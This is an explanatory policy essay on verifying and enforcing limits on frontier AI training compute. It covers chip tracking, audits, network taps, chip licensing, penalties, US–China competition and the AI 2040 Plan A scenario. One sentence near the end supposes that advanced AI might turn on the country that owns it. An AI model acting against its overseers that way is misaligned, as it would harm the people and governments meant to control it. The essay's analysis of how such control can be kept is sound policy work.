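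AI chips are easier to track than data centres. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements recommends tracking chips because many data centres never train AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) points out that this supply chain is more concentrated than that for nuclear technology. Each item that the main group of nuclear exporters controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

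A developer that rents its chips also leaves bills and usage logs with a cloud provider. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that providers check who their largest customers are and what they plan to do, as banks must to prevent money laundering. Banks take that duty seriously partly because of fines, such as the $1.3 billion the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for failing at it. Finally, a large run needs a large staff, any of whom could report it.

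### What stays hidden

None of these clues shows what the chips are doing. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, so a company that is secretly training a model can say it is only serving customers. The building looks the same from above in both cases, and the electricity bill may not show the difference.

Undeclared chips are the other gap in detection. According to Epoch AI, the *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion in AI chips between April and July 2025. American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of using a front company to divert $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to China.

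The AI Futures Project nevertheless thinks inspectors could trace about 98.5% of existing chips, mostly from the size of the data centres and from manufacturers' sales records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the group's work, gives that figure. If the world had 20 million chips like those in the example, the untraced 1.5% would be 300,000 chips. A government that gathered them at one site could finish a run of 10^26 operations in ten days.

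Whether that matters depends on what the limit is for. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A treaty meant to stop anyone from racing far ahead could therefore still work with 300,000 chips hidden, but one meant to prevent every model above 10^26 would fail.

### Checking methods, from cheapest to strongest

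Company reports cost almost nothing, and a regulator can check them against other records. If a developer reports a run of 7 × 10^25 operations but its bills show 50,000 chips working on it for 58 days, enough for 10^26, it has to explain the missing 3 × 10^25. But if a developer leaves out a run altogether, the regulator has no report to check.

Whistleblowers can fill that gap. The person who notices an unreported run may be a contractor who schedules jobs on the chips, so the law should protect contractors and technicians as well as safety researchers. It should also let investigators choose whom to interview. Whistleblowing works much less well in a country that imprisons people for reporting a secret state project.

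Auditors with access to a company's internal records can check what each group of chips did, and they can question the staff. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside the companies, backed by government enforcement, should be enough for a domestic limit. Belfield describes a less intrusive check, in which the auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with an unreported run. This check shows the auditor whether a chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

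Signed software logs make records harder to falsify. Some chips have a sealed-off area that can sign a statement of which program it ran, using a key the operator cannot read. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation followed declared rules, without revealing the model or the data, but producing one still takes far more computing than the original work. A company could probably defeat either method only by tampering with its own hardware, which the AI Futures Project considers unlikely. A government has more skill and more time alone with the chips, so treaty inspectors need devices they control themselves.

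The leading idea is to put devices called network taps on a data centre's cables. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would place them on every cable that carries data in or out. Each tap computes a short fingerprint of the traffic, and any change to the data would change the fingerprint. An inspector can later demand the original data from a randomly chosen moment, and the operator cannot substitute a harmless version because its fingerprint would not match. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* adds a small, separate group of computers that repeats the declared work. If the operator says the chips were answering customers' questions, these computers can run the same model on the same questions and should get the same answers.

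Inspectors need to repeat only a small sample of jobs. If they repeat 1% at random, an operator that includes 100 false jobs has a 37% chance of escaping detection (0.99^100), and one that includes 500 has a chance below 1%. However, the repeated jobs may contain customers' conversations and trade secrets. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own draft treaty.

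The strongest method is to change the hardware so that it can run models but not train them. Training normally requires groups of chips to exchange enormous updates every few seconds, whereas customers' questions and the model's answers contain very little data. If inspectors limited each rack of chips to sending 10 megabytes a second, one full update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take 28 hours to send. But Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which training worked about as well with a hundredth of the usual connection speed. If an operator could compress its updates a hundredfold, each would take 17 minutes, and training would be slow but no longer impractical.

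| Method | What it can catch | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Mistakes and clumsy lies | In use |
| Whistleblower protection | Secret runs that staff know about | In use |
| Auditors inside companies | False accounts of how known chips were used | First trials, at companies' invitation |
| Signed software logs | Altered records | Chip features exist; proofs for large models are research |
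| Network taps and repeated work | Training disguised as customer service | Designs, awaiting demonstrations |
| Slower connections between racks | Ordinary large-scale training | Quick to install, but unproven against new training methods |
| Sealed chips that enforce limits | Forbidden training on those chips | Research, probably years away |

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives a more optimistic assessment, listing the split of compute between training and inference among the things inspectors can verify now or soon. Engineers working on the devices are more cautious. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya writes that it is unclear whether manufacturers could produce enough taps in time, or whether the optical parts would work on the fastest connections. He wants a demonstration on an inference-only data centre first. *Introducing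 Plan A* estimates that the technology will take one to two years, though its author has recommended grants to organisations building it.

A domestic limit can therefore start with the first three methods. An international limit that started tomorrow would have to be cruder. The AI Futures Project says each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips until better checks were ready. Article VII of the draft treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would require owners to turn off their chips wherever inspectors cannot be sure what the chips are doing.

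### The Compute Pause Button

Al Ramiah and colleagues combine many of these methods in a design they call the Compute Pause Button. It follows a chip through its life:

1. Governments set quotas for powerful chips, and each factory reports its output to an international registry. Inspectors also track the machines and materials needed to make chips.
2. Each chip gets a cryptographic identity. The registry records who owns it, where it is and what the owner says it is for, and exporters need a licence to send it abroad.
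3. Cloud providers verify any customer that wants a large amount of compute.
4. The chip comes with a budget of operations. When it has used them up, it stops or slows sharply until an authority issues a new licence, which can arrive on a disk if the site has no internet connection.
5. Limits on connections prevent too many chips from working together.
6. The chips encrypt a finished model's parameters, and nobody can run the model elsewhere without a key from the overseers.

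To shut chips down, the authority stops renewing their licences. Unlike an export ban, this would work on chips that companies had already bought. Inspectors would also have several chances to catch the same violation. A smuggled chip, for example, would be missing from its registered address and would eventually run out of licensed operations.

The hardware is the weakest part of the licensing scheme. The quickest version of the licence is an update to the chip's built-in software, which Al Ramiah and colleagues rate as easy to introduce but poor at resisting tampering. The secure version puts each chip in a sealed box with a second processor that monitors everything the chip does. Nobody makes such a box yet, and the researchers expect it to take several years of research. They also say the scheme fails if the technical controls, the tracking or the law is missing, so by that standard nobody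 could rely on it today.

Even a tamper-proof chip counts only its own operations, while the law limits the total used to train a model. A chip serving customers at 40% of its top speed performs about 10^21 operations a month, so its licence has to allow at least that many. A company with 100,000 chips licensed this way can use them all for one training run and reach 10^26 operations in a month without any chip exceeding its budget.

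Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that developers could split up a run in this way. In one remedy they describe, each processor attaches a receipt to its results, so that an inspector could add up all the compute behind the finished model. That would solve much of the problem, but it needs the sealed boxes. Until those exist, the authority could withhold licences from everyone, which would also shut down ordinary AI services, or it could renew licences only where auditors confirmed what the chips were doing. The second option is sensible, but the system would then be only as reliable as the auditors.

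### What a violator stands to gain

A company that expects to profit from a violation even after paying the fine has little reason to obey. The FRONTIER Act sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its reporting, framework and assessment rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. The maximum rises to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order, and wilful defiance is a crime. In Europe, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

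Suppose a company with $30 billion in annual revenue spends 90 days on a forbidden training run of 10^27 operations. Frontier developers seldom publish what their current runs cost, so this example uses the rate Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, which puts the cost of the computing at about $700 million.

| Penalty | Maximum for one violation lasting 90 days |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary violation | $90 million |
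| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $900 million |
| EU AI Act | $900 million |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Dissolution of the company, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals |

A fine of $900 million is more than the run cost, but the company will compare it with what the model could earn. If the model raised revenue by 10% for a year, it would bring in $3 billion. The $10 million rate also applies only after the Secretary has issued an order, by which time the government already knows about the model. If the company kept the run secret, it would risk a fine of $90 million, or 13% on top of the computing bill. With a one in three chance of getting caught, the expected fine is $30 million. Prosecutors might find several violations in the same conduct, which would raise the total, but a company could still treat it as a business expense.

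A percentage of turnover suits large companies better than a fixed sum, but it fails for a company with no sales. Safe Superintelligence would have faced a fine of at most €15 million. A better fine for breaking a cap would be a multiple of what the forbidden computing cost, and the company should also lose the model and anything earned from it. The Sanders and Casar bill comes closest to this. Its new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*.

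Executives have a stronger reason to comply if they could go to prison, because they can't pass that penalty on to shareholders. If the crime were exceeding a published number of operations, a prosecutor could prove much of the case from the company's own records.

### Would a national limit hand the lead to China?

American fines and prison terms have little effect on a laboratory in China. Opponents of a national limit therefore argue that it would restrain careful American companies and let China overtake them.

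The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. It estimates that China would take longer, about a year, to catch up after an American halt, because Chinese developers would have no newer American models to learn from. The group adds that the United States could speed up again if China came close. Not slowing down also carries a risk, because China may steal a far more powerful model from an American company that can't yet keep out a foreign government's hackers. If the company used a slower period to improve its security, its real lead over China could grow.

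Computing capacity also favours the United States. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated that the Inner Mongolian site, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China's shortage is likely to last. AI chips need fast memory, and Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times the amount China will make for it in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

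These figures make it unlikely that China would leap far ahead during a short American pause, but they offer less reassurance about a fixed cap. At 40% of its top speed, the Horinger site alone could complete 10^26 operations in about 36 days. If American companies obeyed a cap at that level for years, China could train a larger model than theirs without matching their data centres.

Amodei answers that democracies acting alone can slow down only as much as their lead allows. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, they could slow down by four to eight months if Chinese progress does not depend on American models, and by up to a year if it does. A single wait of 60 to 90 days fits within either estimate, but repeated waits would add up. If alignment will take years, a long enough slowdown would require an agreement with China.

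The objection is therefore weak against reports, audits and short waits, but strong against a strict national cap with no end date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in an interview that the United States should regulate at home first, then invite China to match it. The Sanders and Casar bill takes a similar approach. According to MeriTalk, it would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop others from building superintelligence.

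### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled Plan A, a detailed scenario for such an agreement. In its announcement, the project describes the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China begin by declaring their computing sites and halting all new training. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the old ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each country's auditors can inspect. Each government still regulates its own companies.

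After long negotiations, training resumes under a rising limit on capability. Developers must publish their research methods, but keep customers' conversations private and do not release the parameters of their best models. They pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment before superintelligence arrives in 2040.

Kokotajlo estimates that the checking equipment would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. That share would be $6 million to $64 million for a site like Horinger, which Epoch AI estimates cost $6.4 billion. Neither superpower would reject the plan over these costs.

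In the longer term, the deal could break down after both countries have built many more data centres, and they would then resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the plan's answer, "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal failed, each would destroy its chips before its rival could seize them. The idea is ingenious, but both governments would have to put their most valuable industrial equipment within their rival's reach, and a country that planned to cheat would keep its best chips at home.

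The plan also has little detail on how to settle disputes. In the scenario, the response when one country dislikes the other's research is "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". The plan doesn't specify what happens if they do not agree.

The interview gives a 5% to 20% chance that something like Plan A happens. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that Plan A's authors individually said 3% to 15%, and that their analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the chance of adoption is 10%, there is about a 5% chance that the deal happens and is still working well a decade later. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He is right, but the plan is still useful as a list of equipment and agreements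 that somebody would have to prepare.

The AI Futures Project also considers a much longer pause, which it calls Plan S, a serious option, but it leans towards Plan A because it expects any treaty to break down eventually. The history of arms control gives some support to that view. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in 2026.

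### Borrowing from nuclear inspections

Haydn Belfield, of the University of Cambridge, proposes a more gradual route modeled on two nuclear institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safety standards, inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses. The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons. His proposed International AI Agency would write standards for frontier training, monitor whether countries followed them, and help spread the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would then let countries import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules.

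The agency would start with joint tests by national AI safety institutes and move on to remote monitoring and trial inspections. Belfield notes that the IAEA's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. His proposal gives smaller countries a strong reason to join, since they cannot make the chips. China has less reason, because it can make some of its own and has been under American export controls for years. It would still gain something from access to Nvidia's chips, because Huawei's output is low, but the United States would have to offer the access it now withholds.

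The nuclear comparison holds best for the supply chain and the large sites. Dangerous projects in both fields have needed scarce equipment from a few suppliers, and inspectors can combine site visits, cameras, satellite images and records of where every item went. IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s, but this did not stop its nuclear programme. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it later tested nuclear weapons.

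The comparison with nuclear inspections holds less well for what happens inside a site. Enriching uranium leaves physical traces that inspectors can collect with a cloth, whereas a chip can switch between training a forbidden model and serving customers without leaving any. Chemical weapons may be a better comparison, because the same chemicals and equipment often serve both legal and illegal purposes. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose copying a power from the Chemical Weapons Convention that lets any member demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another country. No member used that power in the treaty's first 25 years, so a drafter should not rely on governments to accuse one another. Routine random inspections would avoid the diplomatic strain of an accusation.

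Kokotajlo notes that an AI agreement could be easier than a nuclear one because a government has reasons to limit its own AI projects as well as its rival's. Advanced AI might turn on the country that owns it or make it possible for a president to become a dictator, and nuclear weapons are unlikely to do either. That argument will persuade only leaders who take those dangers seriously, and some leaders might want the power to become dictators.

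The comparison fails most clearly over time, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not changed much in decades, while the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. If it falls tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, a model that takes 50,000 chips today will take 5,000 next year and 500 the year after. Five hundred chips draw 0.7 megawatts and would fit in an ordinary office building, which would look the same as its neighbours in satellite images.
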